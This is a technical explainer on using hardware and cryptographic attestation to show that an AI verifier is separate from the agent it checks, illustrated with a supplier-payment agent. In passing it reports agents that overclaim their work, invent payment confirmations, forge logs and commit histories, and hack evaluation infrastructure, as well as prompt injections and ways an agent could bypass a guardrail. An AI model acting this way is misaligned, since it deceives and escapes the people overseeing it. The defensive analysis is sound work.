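# Proving that an AI verifier is separate from the agent it checks: hardware and cryptographic attestation

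## What separation requires and how remote attestation works

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that plans and takes actions through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment interface. Because agents make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, organisations often add a separate component, called a verifier, to check what the agent does. The verifier may be a rule engine, a classifier, another language model or a test grader. It examines a proposed action or a finished output and returns a verdict. The check is useful to an outsider only if the agent cannot alter, bypass or steer the verifier, and the outsider usually cannot inspect the machines to confirm this. Remote attestation, a procedure in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of what software it loaded, provides part of the evidence. Cryptographic proofs of computation and ordinary system design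 provide other parts.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and prepares transfers. A verifier must approve each transfer. It compares the payee's account number and the amount with the company's records and applies a spending limit. The company's bank has agreed to execute large transfers immediately, without phoning the finance department, if the verifier has approved them. The company is the operator, the organisation that runs both agent and verifier, and the bank is the relying party, the one that acts on the evidence. The bank receives a message that requests a transfer of 48,200 euros and says the verifier approved it, but anyone who can write the request can also add the claim of approval.

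### Why the sender's word is not enough

Agents give unreliable accounts of their own work even when nobody attacks them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of tool calls. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files fitted in every model's context window. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything. The bank would have to rely on the same kind of claim that everything had been checked, though the percentages may not carry over to an accounts department, because the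 tasks were reviews rather than payments and another language model classified the reports.

A joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes provides a case closer to the invoice agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was booking flights. It clicked the Pay button, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown the outcome, and said it could see a dialog with the words "Payment has been completed". No tool output contained that dialog, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent then entered two flights in a calendar as confirmed.

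Asking for a log instead of a statement would help the bank only if the agent could not write to the log. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a classification of failures in coding assistants, reports 86 incidents in which an agent said it had done something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which the agent forged the evidence, for instance with fake terminal logs. In one of them, an agent that had caused a crash produced a false commit history to deflect the blame.

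The operator's word is weak evidence that a verifier is running, because the operator has reasons not to run it. A verifier costs money and will eventually block a payment that someone in the company wants to make. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A developer advertises a safety check on a remote service, but users cannot see whether the developer runs the check, skips it or runs a modified version. They also cannot tell a dishonest developer from one who configured the check carelessly. Publishing the verifier's source code does little to help, because nothing yet connects the published code to the program that is running.

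### Anderson's reference monitor

A version of this problem arose in the time-sharing era, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the main threat as a malicious user who writes programs on the machine to subvert the operating system, on which all separation between users depends. His answer, derived from work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, was a component called the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it.

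- It must always be invoked. Anderson exempted no program, and explicitly included the operating system itself.
- It must be tamper-proof. If somebody can alter the mechanism, nobody can certify the system that relies on it.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, most of them with full privileges, and Anderson considered it virtually impossible to validate such a thing.

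For the payment verifier, "always invoked" means every transfer, even one an administrator types in by hand, needs a verdict before it goes through. "Tamper-proof" means neither the agent nor anyone working through it can raise the spending limit or replace the supplier list.

The size requirement is difficult for an AI verifier to meet. Anderson's mechanism looked up a table of permissions, and a rule engine that compares account numbers with a supplier list could still be small enough. A language model with billions of weights could not, because nobody knows how to read the weights and establish that the model will reject every fraudulent invoice. The code around the model, which accepts the request, calls the model and signs the verdict, can stay small. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protected relay between agents and model providers whose trusted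 path is 851 lines long, which suggests how small such code can be. That relay only passes bytes along unmodified and makes no judgements, so a verifier's wrapper would probably need more code.

### Four claims and three adversaries

The sentence "the verifier is separate from the agent" bundles together at least four claims, and different evidence supports each of them.

1. Integrity: the agent cannot change the verifier, whether its code, its configuration or its model weights.
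2. Secrecy: the agent cannot read the verifier's secrets. The most important secret is the key with which the verifier signs its verdicts, since an agent that holds the key can sign its own approvals.
3. Mediation: the agent cannot act without a verdict.
4. Independence: the verifier's judgement does not fail whenever the agent's does.

Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof corresponds to integrity, and his requirement that it always be invoked corresponds to mediation. His study has no counterpart to independence. Unlike a permission table, a verifier that uses a language model to read invoices might be persuaded into a wrong decision.

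A verifier's secrets can include more than its keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model and wants to hide the scoring rubric, because applicants who know the rubric will write to fit it. A payment verifier's fraud thresholds are also secrets, because an agent that knows the verifier approves every invoice under 5,000 euros can split a larger one to stay below that limit.

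A system can easily satisfy some of the four claims without satisfying the others. If the verifier runs on a sealed machine but the agent's server still holds a working bank credential, integrity and secrecy hold but mediation fails. If every transfer goes through a verifier built on the same model as the agent, mediation holds, but one well-forged invoice may still deceive both of them.

Remote attestation directly addresses only integrity and secrecy. Hardware can report which software it loaded into a protected region, and the protection keeps other software out. Mediation depends on what the bank refuses to execute and who holds its credentials, and a hash of the verifier cannot show that there is no other way to access the bank account. Attestation can offer at most a clue about independence. If the measurements show that the agent and verifier load the same model weights, the bank has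 a reason to doubt that the two are independent.

How hard each claim is to establish depends on which of three adversaries might try to break it.

An agent acting alone can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, such as running commands, writing files, sending network requests, and composing messages to the verifier. A supplier who hides instructions in an invoice counts as the same adversary, because he works through the agent. Ordinary isolation, such as a separate account or machine, may be enough against this adversary, provided the bank believes the operator set it up properly.

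The operator has administrator rights on the machines. Xie and colleagues design against such an adversary, who can run any code on the host, read and write its databases, and observe and forward all network traffic. An operator can start a doctored verifier, or start the genuine one and then ignore it. A cloud deployment has two operators, the company and the firm that owns the servers, and a design may protect against one while trusting the other. Jin and colleagues built their system on Amazon's cloud to catch a cheating developer, and they trust Amazon's virtualisation layer to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

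A person with physical access to the machine can bypass all software by attaching equipment to the circuit board. Xie and colleagues put physical attacks out of scope, as designs of this kind commonly do. Who owns the building therefore matters, because a company that runs the verifier on a server in its own basement has both an operator's control and a physical attacker's access. How well attested hardware withstands such an owner is a separate question.

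An agent can move out of the weakest category. Smyth and colleagues describe a recent incident in which OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. An agent that gains administrator rights on the host effectively becomes the operator, so a design that holds against a hostile operator has some value even for a bank that completely trusts the company running the agent.

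### The attestation procedure

Remote attestation starts from a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The hardware isolates this region so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that hosts virtual machines), cannot read or change its code and memory. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA as the most mature technologies for agents. All three protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

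Isolation alone doesn't help a remote party, because an enclave protects a dishonest verifier just as well as an honest one. The remote party also has to find out what is inside the enclave. Details vary between products, but this takes five steps.

**Step 1: Hashing the software as it loads.** Before a program starts in the protected environment, the platform computes a cryptographic hash of the program's image. This hash is called the measurement. A hash function $H$ maps an input of any length to a short, fixed-length value, and for the functions in use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. If the image includes the spending limit, changing the limit from 50,000 to 500,000 produces a completely different hash.

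**Step 2: extend a register.** Software arrives in pieces, so many platforms accumulate the hashes in a special register. No program can write a value of its choice there. The only permitted operation is to extend the register with a further component:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

Starting from $r_0 = 0$, the platform computes $r_1 = H(r_0 \,\|\, H(\text{firmware}))$, $r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(\text{kernel}))$, and $r_3 = H(r_2 \,\|\, H(\text{verifier}))$, where $\|$ denotes concatenation. The final value depends on every component and on their order.

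An operator might install a modified kernel, the core of the operating system, that imitates the approved one. The firmware hashes the modified kernel into the register before starting it, and the kernel cannot remove that measurement. To reach the approved $r_3$, it would have to find inputs that make $H$ output a prescribed value, which is infeasible. This protection works only if each stage measures the next before handing over control. Nothing measures the lowest stage, usually code in read-only memory, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the manufacturer for that stage.

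In step 3, the party checking the machine sends it a nonce, a fresh number that nobody could have predicted. Without one, the operator could record a good report in March, replace the verifier in April and show the March report to everyone who asked.

**Step 4: sign.** The hardware signs the measurement $m$, the nonce $n$ and some user data $u$ with an attestation key $k$ that no software on the host can read:

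$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m, n, u)$$

The user data field holds bytes that the software in the protected environment supplies. Xie and colleagues put the enclave's communication key there to tie the report to one encrypted connection. Jin and colleagues use the field for a hash of the request and the response. On some platforms, this field holds the nonce.

In step 5, the distant party makes the three checks that Bicakci lists. The signature must be valid under a chain of certificates that ends at the processor's manufacturer. The measurement must equal the reference value that approved software would produce. The nonce must be the one the party has just sent. If the protocol uses user data, the party compares those separately.

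Jin and colleagues simulated forgeries against their implementation on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. When they changed a line of the safety check's code, the measurement failed to match in 10 of 10 attempts. Changing a random byte in the signed document invalidated the signature in 100 of 100 attempts, and a changed response failed to match its hash equally often. A report took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. Running the agent inside the enclave added more overhead, because responses and safety checks took 25% to 38% longer and the enclave needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. The extra delay matters little for invoices. The simulated forgeries were crude, and none involved trying to extract the signing key from the hardware.

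How much the procedure proves depends on who does the hashing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a design, tested in simulation, that includes a monitor. Just before an agent runs, the monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values, and refuses to continue if they don't match. The comparison takes place in the same process as the agent. The paper states that these checks are not signed reports, and that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. This is a sensible guard against silent changes within one organisation. But if the payment company did the same and wrote to the bank that all hashes matched, the bank would again have only the company's word.

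### Who checks whom: the roles in RFC 9334

The usual vocabulary for these exchanges comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. In *RFC 9334* (January 2023), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the roles independently of any particular processor or protocol. One of their opening examples is a bank that refuses to transact with a system unless it knows the system is in a good state.

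Birkholz and colleagues call the party that checks attestation evidence the "Verifier". With that term, the payment example would contain two verifiers, one that judges transfers and one that judges the machine the first one runs on, which would be confusing. So "verifier" here still means the component that checks the agent, and "appraiser" means the party that checks the evidence. "Appraiser" is close to their own name for the activity, "appraisal of Evidence".

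| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The protected machine that runs the payment verifier |
| Verifier (here: appraiser) | Compares the evidence with reference values under a policy | The bank, or a service that the bank trusts |
| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The bank's payment system |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign | The processor's manufacturer |
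| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Whoever reviewed and built the approved verifier |

Evidence can reach the appraiser by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the appraiser, receives a signed result and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the appraiser and waits for the result. A relying party may also appraise the evidence itself, which is the simplest arrangement for a single bank with one verifier to check. A bank with hundreds of corporate customers on different processors would more likely use a dedicated appraiser. Parts for building one already exist. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which applies the IETF roles to records of agents' actions, points to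 Project Veraison, a set of open-source appraisal components, and to a standard token format for attestation claims that the IETF published in 2025.

Attestation fails its purpose if the company appraises its own verifier and sends the bank a certificate of success, because the bank is then trusting the company instead of the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues allow for an arrangement in which the appraiser first attests its own software to the relying party, here the bank. The company could then host the appraiser, as long as the bank checks that machine directly.

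The reference value deserves the same suspicion. If a bank asks the company which hash to expect and stores the answer, it will detect later changes but won't know what it originally approved.

### The bank checks the payment verifier

Suppose an audit firm that the bank trusts has read the verifier's source code. The code fixes the spending limit, generates a signing key at startup, and never releases the private half. The firm compiles the source with a build process that gives the same image every time, and publishes the measurement $R$. The bank stores $R$ together with the root certificate of the processor's manufacturer.

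On Monday morning the company starts the verifier in a confidential virtual machine, and the platform hashes the image as it loads. The verifier generates a key pair with public key $pk$. The bank opens a connection and sends a random nonce $n$. The verifier passes $n$ and $H(pk)$ to the hardware, which returns a signed report that includes both. The verifier sends the report and $pk$ to the bank. The bank follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root, then confirms that the measurement equals $R$, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hash of $pk$ matches the one in the report.

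An hour later the agent prepares the transfer of 48,200 euros. The verifier approves it and signs a verdict token, a single-use statement that it approved this exact transfer. The bank checks the token's signature against $pk$.

At this point the bank has good grounds to believe that:

- a genuine processor from that manufacturer signed the report, unless somebody has broken the hardware or stolen a key;
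- the signing happened after the bank chose the nonce;
- the software that the processor loaded was the image the audit firm built;
- the private key behind $pk$ has stayed inside the protected region.

The belief about the private key depends on both the hardware and the verifier's source code. The hardware keeps other programs out of the region's memory, while the source code keeps the verifier from sending the key to the agent. The bank knows about the source code only because the measurement matched and the audit firm had read the code it represents. A verifier with a debugging command that prints its keys would pass every check in the procedure.

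The bank's own checking software is also part of this chain. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold. Xie and colleagues point out that it includes the relying party's code for checking reports, as well as the enclave and the hardware beneath it. If a programmer at the bank forgets to compare the nonce, the guarantee fails even if the enclave works correctly.

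Several things remain unknown to the bank.

- It does not know whether the verifier is still in the state in which it loaded. A fresh nonce does not settle this. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a nonce shows that the signing came after the challenge, while the values in the report may be much older. If an attacker took over the running verifier at ten o'clock through a flaw in its invoice parser, the hardware would go on reporting the measurement from Monday morning.
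- It knows next to nothing about the agent. The report covers the verifier's machine. Which model prepared the transfer, and with what tools, would need evidence of its own.
- It cannot tell from the report whether the company has other ways to move the money.
- It does not know whether the verifier saw true data. A verifier that faithfully compares an invoice with a falsified purchase order will faithfully approve it.
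- It does not know where the machine stands or who can open the case. Birkholz and colleagues mention that some appraisers for this reason accept only individual devices on premises they control, and not everything a manufacturer has made.
- It cannot yet be sure that the report and the token belong to this company's transfer, and that nobody replayed or relayed them from somewhere else. That depends on what exactly goes into the user data and the token.

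Some of these gaps are engineering problems with known remedies. The doubt about the running state is harder to resolve, because measurement at loading does not cover what happens later.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show whether the code is any good, a limit Xie and colleagues describe as "code identity, not benignity". Bicakci builds his whole proposal around the same limit: attestation can establish that the declared model applied the declared rubric to an unaltered submission, but not that the score was right.

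One of the safety checks that Jin and colleagues ran in their enclave was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. On the test conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. For every unsafe item it missed, the system could still produce a valid cryptographic proof that the check had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. Their scheme also requires the safety check to be open source, so that users can compute the expected measurement. They point out that this lets a malicious developer study the check and practise attacks until one gets past it. For the payment verifier, that developer would be a dishonest company, which could tune its invoices against an exact copy of the verifier before submitting any.

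Keeping the code secret removes that opportunity but creates another difficulty, because an appraiser who compares hashes has to know what the hash stands for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that an agent with proprietary code can prove that a particular program ran, but attestation alone will not persuade anyone that the program has a desirable property unless somebody reveals the code. The survey describes a possible solution in which a language model inside a TEE checks the secret code for known vulnerabilities and backdoors, then issues a score tied to the code's hash. The code never leaves the enclave. This would help a payment-verifier vendor that does not want to publish its fraud rules, but the bank would have to trust the auditing model's ability to detect backdoors, which seems much weaker than trusting a hash function.

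An audit is at least a bounded task when the code is open and short. Xie and colleagues tie their relay's measurement to source code that anyone can rebuild and compare. In a pilot, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules in the source and asked two commercial coding agents to look for them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This result is no more than encouraging, because the pilot used one small program and flaws that the researchers chose themselves. But it shows that Anderson's size requirement still helps auditors, who could not run a comparable test on a language model's weights.

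When a verifier uses a language model, the hash of the weights identifies which model runs but does not determine its verdicts. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Two identical, correctly attested verifiers could therefore disagree about the same invoice.

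Researchers have long tried to attest more than the identity of code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) traces this work from Haldar and colleagues, who proposed "semantic" attestation of higher-level properties, to Kil and colleagues, who argued that attestation has to cover the dynamic properties of a running program, not only its state at startup. The paper's own system attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within constraints derived from its authorised job. For the invoices, it might produce a signed statement that the agent paid only listed suppliers this week. The bank would learn far more from that statement than from a hash. However, some program still has to observe the payments and apply the constraints, and the bank would need to know which program that was and who had read its code.

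## Where the verifier can run, and what each boundary isolates

In the payment example, where the company runs its verifier determines what isolates the verifier from the agent. The verifier can share an enclave with the agent, run at a more privileged level of the agent's virtual machine, or run in its own confidential virtual machine or on separate hardware. More separation gives a hijacked agent fewer ways to reach the verifier, but it usually costs more. A verifier that applies fixed rules can run in most of these places, but one that is a language model usually needs a GPU, and GPUs are harder than CPUs to divide securely between programs.

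### One enclave for both

Jin and colleagues built their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, this way. "Guardrail" is their word for a verifier that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls and responses. Users have to know the measured code, while developers want to keep their agents secret. The platform therefore measures only a wrapper program, $f$, which contains the public guardrail and its configuration. After the measurement, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent $A$ as an input, much as it receives a user's request $x$. It then produces the response

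$$r = f(x, A)$$

and the platform signs the measurement of $f$ together with the hash $H(x, r)$. A user can check both without ever seeing $A$. The developer can also replace $A$ every day, and the measurement will stay the same.

The enclave image contains a minimal Linux kernel, software libraries and a boot script. The script restricts the network to a few proxies, registers the guardrail, and starts a local server that stands in for the language model. It then launches OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with that server as its only model. All the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs go through the server, which applies the guardrail to them. The server doesn't stream responses word by word, so the guardrail can examine each one whole.

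Neither language model ran inside the enclave. The wrapper called the agent's model, GPT-5.1, over the internet and the guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service. The attestation covers the code that requests a verdict from Llama Guard and acts on it, but not the machine that produced the verdict. The wrapper can make sure that it reaches the genuine service by accepting only that service's known certificate. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust the service. For the bank this would be a serious gap, because the company would prove only that it requested a verdict from a remote service.

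In the simulated tampering tests described earlier, the user's checks of the attestation document exposed every forgery. The delays were small for a payments department. A Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and the average response to the same test prompts took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. A slower guardrail, which extracts factual claims from a response and searches the web for each one, took 20 seconds instead of 16. The server with the enclave cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small ordinary one, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime, including its kernel, must fit in the enclave's memory. The value of this protection depends on how accurate the guardrail is, and Llama Guard's F1 score on unsafe content, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.56.

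The weakness of this placement is that the hardware keeps the host out of the enclave but does not isolate the programs inside it from each other. Jin and colleagues warn that the unmeasured agent might bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands in the enclave. Such an agent could presumably stop the local server. It might also send its own text to the program that requests attestation documents, and obtain a valid document for a response that the guardrail never checked. The tampering tests did not cover this case, because the forger always worked from outside the enclave.

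Their remedy is to admit only agents that consist of prompts, which cannot execute, and to fix every flaw in the measured program. All executable code is then public and measured. For the invoice agent, the company could supply instructions for matching invoices to purchase orders but could not add its own script for reading an unusual file format. The prompt-only rule restricts only what the developer adds, so the measured program must also be free of dangerous tools. If the program offers a command line, an instruction hidden in an invoice could lead a prompt-only agent to use it.

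### Privilege levels inside one confidential virtual machine

AMD's SEV-SNP processors can enforce a boundary inside a confidential virtual machine. They support several privilege levels, and a hardware table records which levels may access each page of memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform from the Technical University of Munich that uses these levels and runs many agents in one virtual machine.

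- Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small monitor. It sets the memory permissions of the other levels and keeps a software version of a security chip, in which it records each component that loads.
- Level 1 holds the platform, which controls storage, network and GPU access, and the orchestrator, which starts agents and contains the policy engine.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the service that runs the language model. An agent has no direct input or output here. To call a tool or contact another agent, it has to ask level 1.

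The policy engine is Omega's verifier. Agent providers and users write its rules in a small policy language, and a compiler translates them for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. A rule can restrict the servers an agent contacts, the functions it calls, the values it passes and the number of calls, or it can require a person's consent. The invoice agent's policy might permit the function "transfer" only on the bank's server, for amounts below 50,000 euros and once per task. When the agent requests a call, the engine checks the message against the policy and either forwards it or returns an error. Even an agent that takes over all of level 2 should be unable to read or change the engine's memory.

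Omega measures far more than Proof-of-Guardrail, including the agent and the model, and hashing all of it for every task would be slow. Bodea and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, compared with about 0.2 for a user's input and the result. Their differential attestation protocol uses three phases to avoid repeating this work for every task.

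1. At startup, the processor measures the monitor. The monitor and the firmware then measure what they load, and the boot continues only if each measurement matches a reference value stored in the monitor. The platform also checks the GPU's attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
2. A new user sends a nonce. Omega generates a key pair and obtains a hardware report that contains the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the public key. The user checks the report, and the two sides derive a shared key. They do this only once.
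3. For each task, the user sends a request, a policy and another nonce. Omega hashes the input, the policy and the result, and combines these with the stored measurements of the model and the agent.

After the first task, measuring for a further payment would take about 0.2 seconds instead of nearly 26. This shorter time depends on the stored measurements still matching the software in memory, which a later break-in could change.

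Bodea and colleagues also proved two properties of the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover, against an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. If a user accepts the platform's report, then a genuine Omega instance holds the shared key and the attacker does not. The other property concerns results. Suppose a user accepts at time $t_i$ that $d$ is the answer to request $r$, and $r$ requires a configuration $c$ of application, model, data and agent policy. Then a genuine instance must have computed $d$ earlier under that configuration:

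$$\text{Accept}(r, d)@t_i \,\wedge\, \text{Requires}(r, c) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t_k < t_i : \text{Execute}(d, r, c)@t_k$$

The attacker also learns neither $r$ nor $d$. The prover took about 200 seconds. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the program code, and assumes that the processor and GPU reports are correct.

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted a benchmark with five kinds of attack. In one, a user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars, and hidden text contains an instruction to add 1,000 to the amount first. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies, depending on the kind, and in none with them. In the transfer case, however, the policy only requires a person to confirm, so the result assumes that the person notices the wrong amount. The researchers wrote the policies for attacks they already knew, and the tools were mock-ups.

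Policies only partly restored the agent's usefulness under attack. The strongest of three models made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks under normal conditions, in 71.2% with malicious text in its context, and in 81% when policies were also active. An invoice agent under attack would often fail to pay, which is better than paying the wrong amount. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model request.

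Bodea and colleagues got all these results from a prototype that did not yet enforce the levels in hardware or use the trusted boot. The attack tests therefore show that the rules reject harmful calls, but nobody has shown that this system would stop an agent at level 2 from breaking into level 1. The researchers estimated the time added by the hardware levels separately. A switch to another level and back takes about 0.01 milliseconds, which would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time, and this estimate is believable.

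Omega's threat model leaves out physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as its measurement implies after it passes the check, so Omega's guarantees don't cover a tool that an attacker takes over later. Level 1 is also a concern because the policy engine shares it with Linux and an orchestrator that Bodea and colleagues wrote in Python. This is much more code than Anderson would have accepted, and agents constantly send requests to it.

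*EnclaveX* (2026) describes another way to divide a confidential virtual machine, by putting individual processes in enclaves. The enclaves are meant to protect those processes from container cluster administrators who can log in to the virtual machine. The payment company might need this if its own staff maintain the machine, because memory encryption does not stop an administrator who has an account on it.

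### A confidential virtual machine for each

If the verifier has its own confidential virtual machine, an agent with full administrator rights in another one cannot read or change the verifier's memory. This also simplifies the bank's task, because the verifier's image contains no agent software. The audit firm has less to read, and the company can update the agent without changing the reference value. The two machines still share a processor, its firmware and the hypervisor, which schedules both machines and can stop either.

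Most of the available performance figures come from Bodea and colleagues' comparisons with Omega. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on one host. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million requests, giving each agent its own machine produced a median scheduling delay of 1.8 seconds. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with ordinary containers. Omega, which keeps all agents in one machine, used about a tenth of the memory. Each step took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 7% more than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than with containers.

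Those figures matter to a cloud platform that starts thousands of agents on demand. The payment company needs one verifier, which it starts on Monday morning and leaves running, so it waits the 18 seconds only once and stays far below the limit of 500.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to phones and other edge devices. It puts the agent, the language model and third-party applications into separate confidential virtual machines on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. Each machine starts from a public image and sends its owner a signed measurement. The owner sends the secret part, such as model weights or a system prompt, only after checking this measurement. The machines attest themselves to one another and exchange messages through shared memory that the phone's operating system cannot read. The design replaces trust in a hypervisor of roughly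 300,000 lines of code with trust in firmware of about 27,000.

The separation added less than 5.15% to response times compared with ordinary processes, and less than 2.53% compared with ordinary virtual machines. No commercial processor with Arm's technology was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small single-board computer, where a small model took between one and a half and eight minutes to produce one answer. The percentages may be low because any delay in passing messages is small relative to such long response times.

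The secret part arrives after the measurement, so an outsider who sees only the measurement learns which public image started but not what the owner loaded into it. If the payment verifier received its spending limit this way, the bank could not tell whether the limit was 50,000 or 500,000 euros. For the bank to check the limit, the company would have to put it in the measured image, or the image would need code that reports a hash of everything it receives.

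The connection between the machines needs protection too. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design in which each group of containers runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and a key server releases the model's decryption key only after attestation. The design does not protect network traffic between applications, so they must set up their own secure channels. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, notes that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the memory services, tools and channels around it. If the agent sends transfers to the verifier over an unprotected connection, an administrator in between can change the account number before it reaches the verifier.

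### A separate machine or a security chip

A verifier on a separate server shares no processor, memory or hypervisor with the agent. Even if the agent takes over its entire host, it can only send the verifier messages, so it can attack the verifier only through the code that parses them. The company has to pay for a second server, and each check has to go over the network.

The bank cannot verify this arrangement from outside, because one machine set up to look like two may give the same responses as two separate machines, so it still needs attestation for the verifier's server. Separate hardware also gives little protection against the operator if the same administrators hold the passwords for both servers. The bank could avoid that problem by running the verifier itself. It would then need no attestation, but the company would have to give the bank its supplier list and purchase orders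 and rely on the bank's word about what happens to them.

A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can provide evidence about such a server. Otsuka and colleagues explain that a TPM records the host's boot sequence and configuration in dedicated hardware. It uses extend-only registers like those described earlier, and it can also keep a signing key out of the host's reach. However, the chip does not run the verifier or encrypt the server's main memory. If an administrator leaves the boot sequence unchanged and modifies the verifier afterwards, the chip's report may not show the change.

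Some processors can run small programs in a protected area. Arm TrustZone, which many phones contain, is the best-known example. Abdollahi and colleagues note that manufacturers use it mainly for small services such as authentication and copy protection, and that it has limited memory and gives outside developers little access. A program that compares account numbers with a supplier list could fit there, but a language model would be far too large.

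### When the verifier is a language model

Omega's policy engine needs no GPU because it only evaluates rules. A verifier that judges whether an invoice's wording is suspicious may need a language model, whose weights and working data must also be protected. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting trusted execution environments to this kind of software "a significant engineering challenge", partly because the software needs a lot of memory and its outputs vary.

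An ordinary confidential virtual machine protects only the processor's memory, so when the verifier sends weights and invoices to an ordinary GPU, the host can read them there. A confidential GPU prevents this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's B200 starts in a confidential state and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs, as well as the channel that carries commands. The GPU has its own attestation report, which the bank would have to check in addition to the virtual machine's.

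Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Encryption slows the communication around the GPU's calculations, not the calculations themselves. Telling the GPU to start one piece of work took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test that imitates text generation, the software issued 181 such commands per step, and each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them together, the ratio fell to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only how much confidential mode slowed it.

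A verifier reads a long invoice and writes a short verdict. Asad and Grunseid list long inputs with short outputs among the cases with high overhead. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange large amounts of encrypted data while reading the input. A verifier that fits on one GPU has no such traffic, so the company has a reason to choose a small model.

The verifier may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters inside Intel's CPU-based enclaves. It also tested NVIDIA's older H100 GPU, where confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and concluded that CPU enclaves can be cheaper or more secure than confidential GPUs in some cases. A company that handles a few hundred invoices a day can accept a slow verifier, and leaving out the GPU removes its firmware and drivers from the trusted computing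 base.

#### Sharing an inference server

Omega's language-model service loads each model once and batches requests from several agents, which uses the GPU more efficiently. This gives an operator who already runs a large model for the agent a reason to use the same server for the verifier. But the verifier's prompts and the agent's would then pass through the same program and the same GPU memory.

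Much of that memory holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that this cache needs protection from changes as well as from reading. Someone who alters it can steer a model or bypass a policy without changing the visible prompt. In the payment example, the hash of the verifier's weights would still match and the logged prompt would look correct, but the model would have judged a different text.

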